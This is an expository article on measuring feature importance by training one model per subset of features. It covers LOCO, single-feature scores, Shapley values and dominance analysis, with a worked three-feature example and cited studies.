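# Explaining a model by training one model per subset of features

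## A model for every subset of features

In machine learning, a feature is one input variable of a predictive model, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. People who build such models, or use them to study something else, often want to know which features matter and how much. One way to find out is to train a separate model on each subset of the features and compare how well the models predict unseen cases. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) likens this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance. The early users it names include Lipovetsky and Conklin, who fitted separate linear regressions to subsets of features in 2001, and Štrumbelj and colleagues, who used separate models to explain individual predictions in 2009.

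The comparison produces a table with one score per subset. Three features give eight scores, and each further feature doubles the number. People disagree about how to use such a table to judge whether one feature matters more than another, and they can disagree even when it has only eight scores.

### Filling in the table

The procedure needs a learner, which here means everything that turns data into a model: the algorithm, its settings and any tuning. The steps are as follows.

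1. Choose a learner and a measure of how well a model predicts.
2. Split the cases into a training set and a test set.
3. For each subset S of the features, delete all the other columns from the training set and run the learner on what remains.
4. Score each model on the test set, with the same columns deleted, and enter the result beside S.

The test set matters because a model can partly memorise the cases it trained on. An extra column of pure noise will usually improve the fit to the training data, so scores from that data would make every feature look useful.

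The entry beside S is the subset score, v(S): how much better a model trained only on the features in S predicts unseen cases than a model with no features at all. A model with no features can only make the same guess every time, for instance the average outcome. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, write the ideal version as

v(S) = R\*(∅) − R\*(S),

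where R\*(S) is the lowest expected error that any predictor could reach with the features in S, and R\*(∅) is the error of the best constant guess. Nobody has the best predictor in practice, so the trained model stands in for it. When the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, dividing v(S) by the outcome's variance gives R², the share of the variance that the model predicts. If the outcome has a variance of 100 and the model on S leaves a mean squared error of 45, R² is 0.55.

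Most algorithms have settings to tune, such as the depth of a decision tree, and step 3 requires deciding whether to retune them for each subset. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tune once, on the full feature set, and reuse the settings for every smaller model. They acknowledge that these settings may not suit a smaller model. If they don't, that model scores too low and the features it lacks look more important than they are. The book chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a guide to the version that drops one feature at a time, doesn't favor either approach. Fixed settings take less computation and keep the new models closer to the original, while retuning gives better insight into how the features relate to the outcome.

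Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, carried out the whole procedure on 34,537 samples from 7,279 hospital stays, with up to 11 sources of data, including chest X-rays, laboratory results and written notes. For each of two tasks, predicting length of stay and predicting death within 48 hours, they trained 2,047 models, one for every non-empty combination of the 11 sources. Ten diagnostic tasks with ten sources each brought the total to 14,324 models. They measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They assigned the empty subset an AUC of 0.5, the score for random guessing, without training a model.

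### Why the models have to be new ones

Most models need all their features to make a prediction, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, so a feature can't simply be switched off in a trained model. A regression with three coefficients, for example, needs three numbers. One option is to replace the feature's value with a zero or with values drawn from other cases, and a later section covers methods of that kind. The alternative is to run the same learning algorithm again on the same training cases without the feature, so that the new model can use the remaining features to make up for the missing one as far as they allow.

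This limits how the result can be interpreted. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* notes that the result describes the learner, and how training responds when a column is removed, rather than one model.

Researchers can also include or exclude features in groups, as Soenksen and colleagues did when they treated a whole data source as one unit. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, used about 800 features of HIV's outer protein to predict whether a particular antibody neutralises the virus, but had only 611 virus samples. They sorted the features into 14 groups on biological grounds, such as the sites where the antibody binds, and removed one group at a time. The groups overlapped, so a feature in two groups was removed with either one. Two methods of estimating importance ranked the same three groups among the highest, but their results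 for individual features were less consistent, probably because many correlated features shared the predictive information.

### An example with three features

An invented example will serve from here on. It has three features, A, B and C, and the score is R².

| Features in S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.40 |
| B | 0.38 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A, B | 0.42 |
| A, C | 0.55 |
| B, C | 0.52 |
| A, B, C | 0.57 |

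A and B carry much of the same information about the outcome, as two laboratory tests for the same condition would. Each predicts well alone, but together they reach only 0.42, whereas two unrelated features with separate, additive effects would reach 0.78. C is a weak predictor alone and adds somewhat more when A or B is present.

Two correct calculations on the same eight scores can rank the features' importance differently. Removing C from the full set lowers the score from 0.57 to 0.42, a loss of 0.15. Removing A instead lowers it by 0.05, and removing B by 0.02, so C ranks first. When we use each feature alone, A scores 0.40, B 0.38 and C 0.10, so C ranks last.

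Removing A and B together lowers the score from 0.57 to 0.10, a loss of 0.47, although the losses from removing each one separately add up to 0.07. Removing one feature at a time cannot show this, because whichever of the two remains makes up for the missing one.

### Explaining is not the same as choosing a subset

Readers who know some statistics may recognise the table from feature selection, the search for a good subset of features to keep. That task overlaps with explaining a model. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) lists three aims of selection: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. The first two aims require only a subset that predicts well. In the example, someone who can measure only two features should choose A and C, which reach 0.55, and ignore B.

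That is sound advice about measurement, but it would be a poor explanation. B alone predicts nearly as well as A, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that B has nothing to do with the outcome. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) reports a real example with nine groups of psychological features. A model trained on the top three groups, which covered life and trauma events, personality traits and a battery of neuropsychological tests, predicted almost as well as one trained on all nine. Yet the other six groups each had a non-trivial importance score. The paper interprets this to mean that the six groups are predictive on their own but correlate too strongly with the top three to add predictive power.

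An explanation here assigns a number to every feature, including those that a selection method would leave out of the set it returns.

### Prediction, reliance and cause

"A is an important feature" can mean that A predicts the outcome in the population, that a particular trained model relies on A, or that A causes the outcome. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

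Population importance is the importance a feature would have if one knew the best possible predictor for every subset. It is a property of the population the data came from, so *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) holds that its definition should not involve any particular algorithm. Subset training estimates this quantity, but how well it does so depends on the learner. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, construct a case where the estimate is badly wrong. Let X₁ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let X₂ be its square, and let the outcome equal X₂. X₁ determines the outcome exactly, so X₂ adds nothing in the population. But a learner that fits only straight lines cannot square X₁, so its R² falls from 1 to 0 when X₂ is removed.

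Real learners usually err by less. In one of Zhao and Williamson's simulations, two of sixty features determined the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Removing the first of these two raised the mean squared error of the best possible predictor by 0.071. The increase was also 0.071 for a logistic regression, which had the right form for these data, but 0.057 for an ordinary linear model. It would be misleading to call 0.057 the importance of the feature without adding "for a linear model".

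Fitted-model importance is how much a particular trained model relies on a feature, and it cannot be determined from the table of subset scores. Raskutti and colleagues give the case of two identical features, either of which determines the outcome. One model may average the two and another may use only the second. Both predict perfectly and the subset scores are the same either way, but only the first model responds to changes in the first feature. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, contrast a scientist with an engineer, both studying genes whose activity is highly correlated. The scientist should count the genes as equally important, since they hold the same information about the disease. The engineer, who has to understand a specific model, cares only about the genes that model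 uses.

The two kinds of importance can produce different rankings on real data. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) used nine features in five groups to predict whether a computing job that holds processors will ever be ready to run. They applied SHAP, a method that divides a trained model's predictions among its features, and the group describing the type of job ranked first with 38.3% of the total, ahead of the job's declared duration with 25.6%. When they removed each group instead, duration ranked first: the AUC fell by 0.067 without duration and by 0.033 without the job-type group. Duration also led when they trained on each group alone, with an AUC of 0.657 against 0.615 for the job-type group. Zhang and Liao note that part of the job-type group's lead under SHAP is an artefact, because SHAP totals grow with the number of features in a group,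 and the job-type group has four features while duration has one.

Causal importance is different again. A feature is causally important if intervening on it would change the outcome. Suppose X changes M, and M changes the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues use this chain to show that a cause can add nothing to prediction, because X provides no further information about the outcome once M is among the features. A feature can also help prediction without being a cause. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of reoffending, where past crimes help to predict future ones but, according to the paper, don't cause them. This is open to dispute, since a criminal record could lead to reoffending by making someone lose a job, but subset scores alone can't settle the question. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for computing importance scores, also warns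 that a high score does not imply a causal effect. Raskutti and colleagues show that if an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, then under standard conditions the feature is associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect on it.

### The positions and what divides them

Researchers defend several ways of measuring a feature's importance from the table. LOCO importance (leave-one-covariate-out, where "covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature) is the score with all features minus the score with all but that one, and it puts C first in the example. Single-feature importance is the score of a model trained on that feature alone, and it puts A first. Shapley importance averages a feature's gain over all the orders in which the features could be added. Catav and colleagues argue for using the most that a feature adds to any subset, here called largest-gain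 importance. Another proposal counts only the models that predict well. People who want to understand one trained model may choose not to retrain at all.

The positions differ in how they credit redundant features. A and B can share the credit for the information they have in common, each receive it in full, or each receive almost none. The positions also differ in their sensitivity to noise. B's loss of 0.02 might vanish with a different split of the data, and this affects a reading that depends on small differences more than one that depends on large ones. Finally, some readings need only a handful of models, while others, computed exactly, need the whole table.

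## Importance as what is lost when a feature is left out

A hospital that already records many things about its patients may want to know what one particular laboratory test contributes. The direct way to find out is to train a model with every feature, train another without the test, and compare the two. LOCO importance is the difference between their scores:

LOCO(j) = v(all features) − v(all features except j).

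The error of the model with no features cancels out of this subtraction, so LOCO is also the error of the model trained without the feature minus the error of the full model.

1. Run the learner on all p features and measure the model's error on the test set.
2. For each feature j, delete its column from the training and test sets, run the learner again and measure the new error.
3. Subtract the full model's error from each new error.

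This takes p + 1 trainings, so twenty features need 21 models, whereas the complete table needs more than a million. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* also allows dividing the errors instead of subtracting them. If the outcome in the invented example has a variance of 100, the full model's error is 43 and the error without C is 58, which gives a difference of 15 and a ratio of 1.35. The ratio depends heavily on the full model's error. If that error were 5, the same difference of 15 would give a ratio of 4.

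LOCO is simple enough to program by hand, but few packages include it. The paper on *xplainfi*, an R package, compares nine packages and finds LOCO in only two, xplainfi itself and the older vimp. The other seven mainly explain models that the user has already trained.

### The original proposal

Jing Lei, Max G'Sell and colleagues introduced LOCO in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). They wanted a measure of importance that would still make sense if the model was wrong. A coefficient in a linear regression is hard to interpret when the true relationship isn't linear, but one can measure how much worse any model's predictions become without a feature.

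Their version splits the cases into two halves and trains on one of them, with and without feature j. For each case in the other half they compute the excess error,

Δⱼ = |Y − prediction without j| − |Y − prediction with j|,

where Y is the outcome. They suggest summarising these values by their median, which is more stable in practice than the mean.

Lei and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 200 cases and 500 features, of which only five affected the outcome. They used the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Trained on half the cases, it kept the five real features and 12 irrelevant ones. They then retrained it without each of these 17 features in turn. On the held-out half, the importance estimates were well above zero for the five real features and close to zero for the other 12. LOCO separated the two kinds with 18 runs of the lasso,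 because the 483 features already discarded didn't need scores. However, the features were independent of one another, which is the easiest case for the method.

The excess error can also be estimated for each case separately, so it can show where a feature matters. Lei and colleagues ran another simulation in which one feature affected the outcome only when its value was negative and another only when its value was positive. They computed a range for the excess error of each of 1,000 cases. For both features, the ranges that lay entirely above zero belonged to cases where the feature affected the outcome.

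### Accuracy lost and predictions moved

When the error is squared, LOCO measures two things at once: how much accuracy the model loses and how far its predictions move. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the identity behind this. Let μ(X) be the best prediction from all the features, which is the average outcome among cases with those feature values, and let μ₋ⱼ(X) be the best prediction without feature j. Then

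E[(μ(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] = Var(Y)(R² − R²₋ⱼ),

where E is the average over the population, and R² and R²₋ⱼ are the scores of the two predictors. To derive it, split the error of the smaller predictor into two parts:

Y − μ₋ⱼ = (Y − μ) + (μ − μ₋ⱼ).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + E[(μ − μ₋ⱼ)²] + 2E[(Y − μ)(μ − μ₋ⱼ)].

The last term is zero. Among cases with the same feature values, μ − μ₋ⱼ is a constant, and Y − μ averages to zero because μ is the average outcome of exactly those cases. Therefore

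E[(μ − μ₋ⱼ)²] = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ)²] − E[(Y − μ)²].

By the definition of R², the errors on the right are Var(Y)(1 − R²₋ⱼ) and Var(Y)(1 − R²), and subtracting them gives the identity.

Suppose the scores for A, B and C came from the best possible predictors, and the outcome again has a variance of 100. Removing C then raises the mean squared error by 15, so the predictions change by a root-mean-square average of about 3.9, the square root of 15. Removing A changes them by about 2.2, and removing B by about 1.4. Verdinelli and Wasserman give another equivalent form, which is the variance that remains in the best prediction when every feature except j stays fixed, averaged over the population. Specialists in sensitivity analysis call this the upper Sobol' index.

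LOCO can't be negative in the population, because the best predictor can always ignore a useless feature, but it can be negative with trained models. In *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted bike rentals better without the feature that marked holidays, so that feature's score was negative. The two sides of the identity also no longer match when the models are trained. If two models differ only through chance in training, the average squared difference between their predictions still gives a useless feature a positive score, while the difference in their test errors could be positive or negative. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen state that LOCO approaches its population value if both trained models approach the best predictors.

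The definition also works with measures other than squared error, but the identity does not hold for them. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* simulates a yes-or-no outcome that depends on two independent features. Without the weaker feature, the best achievable accuracy falls by 0.136 and the best achievable AUC by 0.105. Without the stronger one, they fall by 0.236 and 0.221. The stronger feature is 1.7 times as important by accuracy and 2.1 times as important by AUC. A claim that one feature matters "twice as much" as another therefore means little without the measure used.

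### The argument from plain meaning

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a slightly modified LOCO over its main alternative, Shapley importance. Their main reason is that LOCO has a clear meaning, which is the rise in prediction error when we drop the feature. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, and whether a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. They also point out that most subsets make poor models, and see no reason to count a feature's contribution to those.

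They also object to the amount of computation Shapley values need. Accurate estimates require a number of subsets proportional to the number of cases, so a large dataset can require thousands of trainings. They think this extra work has "little to offer beyond LOCO", especially since correlation between features distorts both measures. They acknowledge the distortion in LOCO, which is zero for each of two identical features, and a later section covers their correction.

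The argument about computation is strong, but the one about meaning is slightly overstated, because a Shapley score computed from R² is also an amount of R². Unlike a LOCO score, though, it can't be checked by training a single pair of models. People might also use either of the two LOCO models in practice, since each has all or nearly all of the features.

Ryan Tibshirani, who helped develop LOCO, is less sure that its scores are easy to interpret. His talk *LOCO* (Tibshirani, 2018) lists among the method's drawbacks that the raw score is not on an intuitive scale and that it depends on the algorithm and the size of the training set. The scale is easy to fix by dividing the score by the spread of the outcome, as R² does for squared error. Using cross-validation to choose among several algorithms makes the score depend less on any one of them.

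He considers another problem more serious. A score from a single split measures how important feature j is to models trained on those cases, but a researcher usually wants to know how important it is to the learning algorithm on any sample of that size. A confidence interval for the first quantity need not cover the second.

### Deciding whether to drop a measurement

LOCO is most useful for deciding whether to keep collecting a feature. Suppose A and B are laboratory tests and a clinic wants to stop paying for B. If the clinic keeps all the other features and trains a new model without B, R² will fall from 0.57 to 0.55. The clinic can weigh that loss of 0.02 against the price of the test. B's score of 0.38 on its own is irrelevant to the decision, because the clinic will not use B alone.

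*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) objects that retraining produces an entirely different model, which makes the comparison doubtful. Dankers, Kronseder and Wagner, in *Introduction to Feature Importance*, raise the same concern about using LOCO to assess a fixed model. LOCO is indeed a poor tool for auditing a model already in use. But if a clinic drops a test, it can't keep using a model that needs the result, so the retrained model is the relevant one.

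The smaller model must be built without feature j from the start. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) defines the importance of j as the increase in error from having no access to j, both when selecting and when estimating the model. If the analyst used all the features to choose which ones to keep, and left j out only afterwards, j would still have influenced the smaller model.

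LOCO scores apply to one removal at a time. Once the clinic has dropped B, the loss from dropping A rises from 0.05 to 0.45, because the model can no longer use B in A's place. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* therefore advises removing a single feature and recomputing all the scores before considering another removal. Repeating LOCO in this way amounts to backward selection, an old method of choosing a subset of features. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of feature-selection methods, includes LOCO and retrains an ensemble of decision trees once per feature for every split of the data. It warns that this takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Several researchers have looked for shortcuts, such as the ensembles of small models that *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes.

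A small loss isn't always a good reason to drop a feature. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* uses a random forest to predict the sex of penguins from their measurements. LOCO suggests that species could safely be dropped from the model, but the author would keep it because the model has to be able to tell the species apart.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* adapts the same subtraction to rules that decide which patients to treat, where prediction error can be the wrong thing to measure. The value of a rule is the average outcome if everyone followed it. A feature's importance is how much that value falls from the best rule that can use every feature to the best rule that can't use this one. The result can differ sharply from ordinary LOCO. If age predicts survival but the same treatment is better at every age, leaving out age would make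 predictions worse but wouldn't change the treatment decisions.

### Leaving out a group

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines leave-one-group-out importance as the score with all features minus the score without the group's features. It needs only one retraining per group, so it can be practical for a dataset with hundreds of features in a few groups. In the example with three features, it gives the following losses in score.

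| Left out | Score of the rest | Loss | Sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.05 | |
| B | 0.55 | 0.02 | |
| C | 0.42 | 0.15 | |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| A and C | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The separate losses add up to roughly the joint loss for the two pairs that include C, but to far less than the joint loss for A and B. A clinic that looked only at the separate losses might cancel both tests, expecting R² to stay at about 0.50, and end up with 0.10. A joint loss well above the sum is a sign of redundant features. A joint loss well below the sum occurs when features work only together, since removing either one then lowers R² nearly as much as removing both.

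Au and colleagues simulated redundant features in a dataset of 1,000 cases with three groups of ten features. The features in groups 1 and 2 were noisy versions of one hidden variable, U, and those in group 3 were noisy versions of another, V. The outcome was 2U + V plus a little noise. They used a support vector machine, a flexible learner that can fit curves. Leaving out group 1 or group 2 changed its mean squared error by 0.01 or less, while leaving out group 3 raised it by 1.01, almost exactly the variance that V contributes. U contributes four times as much variance, but groups 1 and 2 each appeared unimportant because either could replace the other.

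They then added groups one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, on 100 random subsamples of the data. Group 1 came first 46 times and group 2 came first 54 times. Group 3 always came next, and the average error fell from 1.2 to 0.2. Adding the remaining group reduced the error by more than 0.001 in only 15 of the 100 runs. The near-even split between groups 1 and 2 shows that they are interchangeable. Their leave-out scores alone could not show this, because two groups of pure noise would also have scored about zero.

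*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* recommends leaving out several features at once when they depend on one another, but an analyst may not know which features belong together. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest and computing its loss, then repeatedly adding the feature most strongly correlated with the group and computing the joint loss, until the group contains every feature. For A in the example, the loss would be 0.05 alone, 0.47 with B added, and 0.57 with C added as well. The jump when B is added shows that B was masking A. They tried this on 1,000 simulated cases with ten features, three of them correlated at 0.95, and the distortion in the loss became less severe as the group grew.

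### The score of a feature alone

Single-feature importance is v({j}), the score of a model trained on feature j alone, whereas LOCO measures what the feature adds when all the others are present. Some researchers call single-feature importance leave-one-covariate-in. Computing it for all p features takes p trainings, each on a single column.

A feature's LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) importance can differ from how well it predicts the outcome on its own if it is a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with another that matters. The *xplainfi* paper uses simulated data in which the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. A third feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but is not in the formula, and a fourth, x₄, is irrelevant. LOCO with a random forest gave 0.753 to x₁ and 0.498 to x₃, but only 0.002 to x₂ and 0.004 to x₄. If the features have equal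 variances, x₂ alone could predict about half of the outcome's variance, while x₃ alone could predict only a fifth. LOCO is therefore the better choice here for finding which features the outcome depends on.

If x₁ required an expensive scan and x₂ a cheap blood test, someone who could afford only one would want to know how well x₂ predicts alone. Au and colleagues recommend the group version for such situations, for instance when a diagnosis could draw on costly imaging data or when the budget allows only one set of measurements. They also suggest using it to build scientific theories, where a researcher may ask which group of behaviours is most predictive by itself.

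Single-feature scores can also be used for screening. With thousands of features, an analyst can train a small model on each and discard the features that score near zero before running heavier computations. The *xplainfi* paper calls the single-feature version "rarely useful in practice" because it amounts to studying the association between two variables, for which statisticians have more suitable tools such as correlation measures. That objection is fair if the analyst only wants to know about association, but a retrained model also gives a score in the same units as LOCO, so the two can be compared directly. Feature A scores high alone but removing it causes only a small loss, which suggests that it is redundant. Removing C causes a loss larger than C's score alone, so C contributes more in combination with other features than by itself.

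Screening features one at a time can discard useful ones, because a feature that helps only in combination with others scores zero. For example, an outcome might be 1 if two fair coins land differently and 0 if they land the same. Knowing either coin alone leaves the outcome at fifty-fifty, so each coin has a single-feature importance of 0. Both coins together determine the outcome, so R² is 1, and removing either one lowers R² to 0. Each coin therefore has a LOCO importance of 1, but a screen based on single features would discard both.

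Looking at both scores is safer but still not enough. If a third feature is an exact copy of the second coin, the second coin still scores 0 alone, and its LOCO importance also falls to 0 because the copy can replace it. Yet adding the second coin to a model that has only the first raises R² from 0 to 1. That gain appears only in the middle of the table, among subsets that are neither single features nor nearly complete. With twenty features, those subsets make up all but 42 of the 1,048,576 entries.

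## Importance as the average gain over all subsets

Shapley importance averages what a feature adds to each subset of the other features, so it uses every entry in the table, whereas LOCO and single-feature importance use only the two ends. Several researchers independently arrived at this average while trying to divide up the R² of a regression, most of them without using game theory, where the Shapley value comes from.

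### From one order to all orders

An analyst can add features to a model one at a time and credit each feature with the rise in R² when it enters. The credits always add up to the R² of the full model, but each feature's credit depends on the order. In the example with A, B and C, A's credit is 0.40 if it enters first and 0.04 if it enters right after B.

Features sometimes have a natural order. A sociologist might enter parents' income before a child's schooling because the income came earlier. William Kruskal, in *Relative Importance by Averaging over Orderings* (1987), found this kind of accounting relatively acceptable when the features have a relevant, known order, and suggested averaging over all the orders when they don't. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had already proposed such an average in a 1980 textbook. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear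 Models*, think it probably attracted little attention at the time because it required so much computation. Even ten features require 1,024 regressions.

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold averaged the plain gains, but Grömping points out in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) that Kruskal mainly suggested a variant whose results don't add up to R². This variant divides each gain by the variance still unexplained at that point, so B's gain of 0.02 after A counts as 0.02/0.60, or 0.033. The averages over all orders are then about 0.26 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.20 for C. They add up to more than 0.68, although the full model has an R² of only 0.57. Later work mostly averages the plain gains.

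Chevan and Sutherland reintroduced the average in 1991 as "hierarchical partitioning" and allowed other measures of fit. A year later Stufken pointed out that it was the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of players who cooperate. Here the features are the players, and v(S) is what the group S can win by itself. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, applied Shapley's rule to linear regression explicitly. They wanted to deal with strongly correlated features, which can distort regression coefficients and give a useful feature a negative share of R². For example, an older method multiplies each feature's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. The products add up to R², but Grömping rejects the method because some of them can be negative.

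### The formula and the example

For p features, the Shapley importance of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every subset S that lacks j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before j and (p − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of p! orders in total. The same quantity is therefore an average over orders:

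φ(j) = (1/p!) Σ [v(features before j, and j) − v(features before j)],

where the sum now runs over all p! orders. The subset form takes less work. Ten features have 3,628,800 orders, but only 512 subsets lack any given feature.

Three features have six orders, and the scores from the example give these gains:

| Order of entry | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
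| A, C, B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| B, C, A | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| C, A, B | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.232 | 0.207 | 0.132 |

Every row adds up to 0.57, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The subset form gives the same result. For A, the empty subset and the subset {B, C} each have a weight of 1/3, while {B} and {C} each have a weight of 1/6:

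φ(A) = 0.40/3 + 0.04/6 + 0.45/6 + 0.05/3 = 0.232.

This ranking agrees with single-feature importance and disagrees with LOCO, but the amounts differ from both. A's importance is much lower than its single-feature score because, in half the orders, B enters before A and supplies most of the same information. C's importance is slightly higher than its single-feature score.

The calculation also works for groups of features. If A and B are two tests from the same laboratory, an analyst may want to allow only the orders in which they enter next to each other. Four of the six orders qualify, and averaging over those gives 0.235 for A, 0.210 for B and 0.125 for C. Game theorists call these averages Owen values. The two tests together get 0.445, which is also what the Shapley formula gives if A and B enter as a single unit. Grouping changes C's importance slightly, although the scores stay the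 same.

*Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit according to Shapley and Owen* (Huettner and Sunder, 2012) used Owen values to divide the R² of a regression of hourly wages for 850 German men. The full model had an R² of 0.501. Years of schooling, a short test of cognitive ability and the interaction between them together accounted for 33.2% of this R², with 21.9% from schooling alone. Region accounted for 16.2% and firm size for 14.7%.

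### Other learners and other scores

The formula works with any learner, not just linear regression. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define the average using the best possible predictor on each subset and any measure of how well it predicts, which makes the average a form of population importance. They estimate it from a random sample of subsets, and a later section covers this method.

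Acemoglu and colleagues set out three conditions on the score that make the importance values easy to interpret: adding a feature never lowers the score, a model with no features scores zero, and a perfect model scores one. The R² of a linear regression meets all three on the data used to fit it. AUC doesn't, because random guessing scores 0.5. This baseline doesn't change the gain from adding a feature, but it means the importances add up to the full model's AUC minus 0.5, or 0.30 for a full model with an AUC of 0.80.

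Adding a feature can lower the score on a test set, so Shapley importance, like LOCO, can be negative. Williamson and Feng report that in practice their negative estimates are close to zero, with 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

### A stricter comparison

An average can hide how much a feature's gain varies between orders. In each of the six orders, A's gain is either at least 0.40 or at most 0.05, so its average of 0.232 isn't close to its gain in any order. In *Dominance Analysis* (1993), the psychologist David Budescu used the same table to compare features in more detail. One feature completely dominates another if it adds more to every subset that contains neither of them.

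To compare A with B, we need the two subsets that lack both, which are the empty one and {C}. A adds 0.40 to the empty subset and B adds 0.38. A adds 0.45 to {C} and B adds 0.42. A therefore completely dominates B. A doesn't dominate C, because it adds more than C to the empty subset but less to {B}, where A adds 0.04 and C adds 0.14. Neither B nor C dominates the other, since B adds more to the empty subset and C adds more to {A}.

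There is also a weaker relation called conditional dominance. It compares the features' average gains separately for each position in the order:

| | Entering first | Entering second | Entering third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.245 | 0.05 | 0.232 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.207 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.15 | 0.132 |

A has a higher value than B at every position, so it conditionally dominates B, but C overtakes both in the last position. The final column is the Shapley importance again, since averaging the three positions gives the same result as averaging the six orders. A feature with a higher value in that column "generally" dominates one with a lower value. Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but the reverse implications don't hold.

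If one feature completely dominates another, it also has the higher LOCO, single-feature and Shapley importance. *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis* (Luchman, 2024) uses a linear regression to predict the fuel economy of 32 cars from the number of cylinders, the type of transmission and the number of carburettors. The full model has an R² of 0.811, of which Shapley importance assigns 0.417 to cylinders, 0.216 to transmission and 0.178 to carburettors. Cylinders completely dominate both other features and transmission completely dominates carburettors, so all three measures rank the features in the same order.

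Such clear results are harder to get with many features. With twenty features, each pair requires 262,144 comparisons, and a single exception rules out complete dominance. Luchman's software therefore reports the proportion of subsets in which one feature beats the other. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, finds the full pattern of comparisons complex and confusing, and thinks researchers might do better to spend the effort improving the model.

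Grömping recommends a simpler supplement, the "joint contribution", which is a feature's score alone minus its Shapley importance. It is positive for A (0.168) and B (0.173), whose information overlaps, and negative for C (−0.032), which adds more in combination with other features than alone.

Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams simulated data to see how often eight methods correctly identified the dominant predictor. Budescu's method and a newer one by Johnson did better than the commonly used methods. This is encouraging, but the test depends on how the researchers defined the dominant predictor, and people who disagree about importance may disagree about that definition too.

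### Four axioms and a theorem

Kruskal's argument for averaging was practical: without a reason to prefer one order, use them all. Shapley's result offers a more ambitious justification. It concerns rules that take any table of scores and assign a number to each feature, and it starts from four requirements:

- **Efficiency.** The numbers add up to the score of the full model.
- **Symmetry.** If two features are interchangeable, so that adding either one to any subset without them gives the same score, they get the same number.
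- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If we add two tables entry by entry, the numbers for each feature add up as well. If an analyst averages the scores from two test sets, for instance, the importances are the averages of those from each test set.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms because Shapley's original version combines efficiency and dummy into one. Shapley proved that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all three.

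The example can be used to follow the proof. Any table of scores can be split into pieces, one for each non-empty subset, where a piece counts towards a score only if all the features in its subset are present. The pieces for single features are their scores, which are 0.40 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.10 for C. The pieces for A and B add up to 0.78, but the two features together score 0.42, so the piece for {A, B} is −0.36. Similarly, the piece for {A, C} is 0.05 and the piece for {B, C} is 0.04. These six pieces add up to 0.61, but all three features together score 0.57, so the piece for {A, B, C} is −0.04.

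The axioms leave no choice about how to divide a piece. Features outside its subset add nothing to it, so by the dummy axiom they get none of it. Those inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal parts, and by efficiency the parts add up to the whole piece. Linearity then lets us add up the parts. A gets all of its own piece, half of each piece it shares with one other feature and a third of the last one:

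φ(A) = 0.40 − 0.18 + 0.025 − 0.013 = 0.232.

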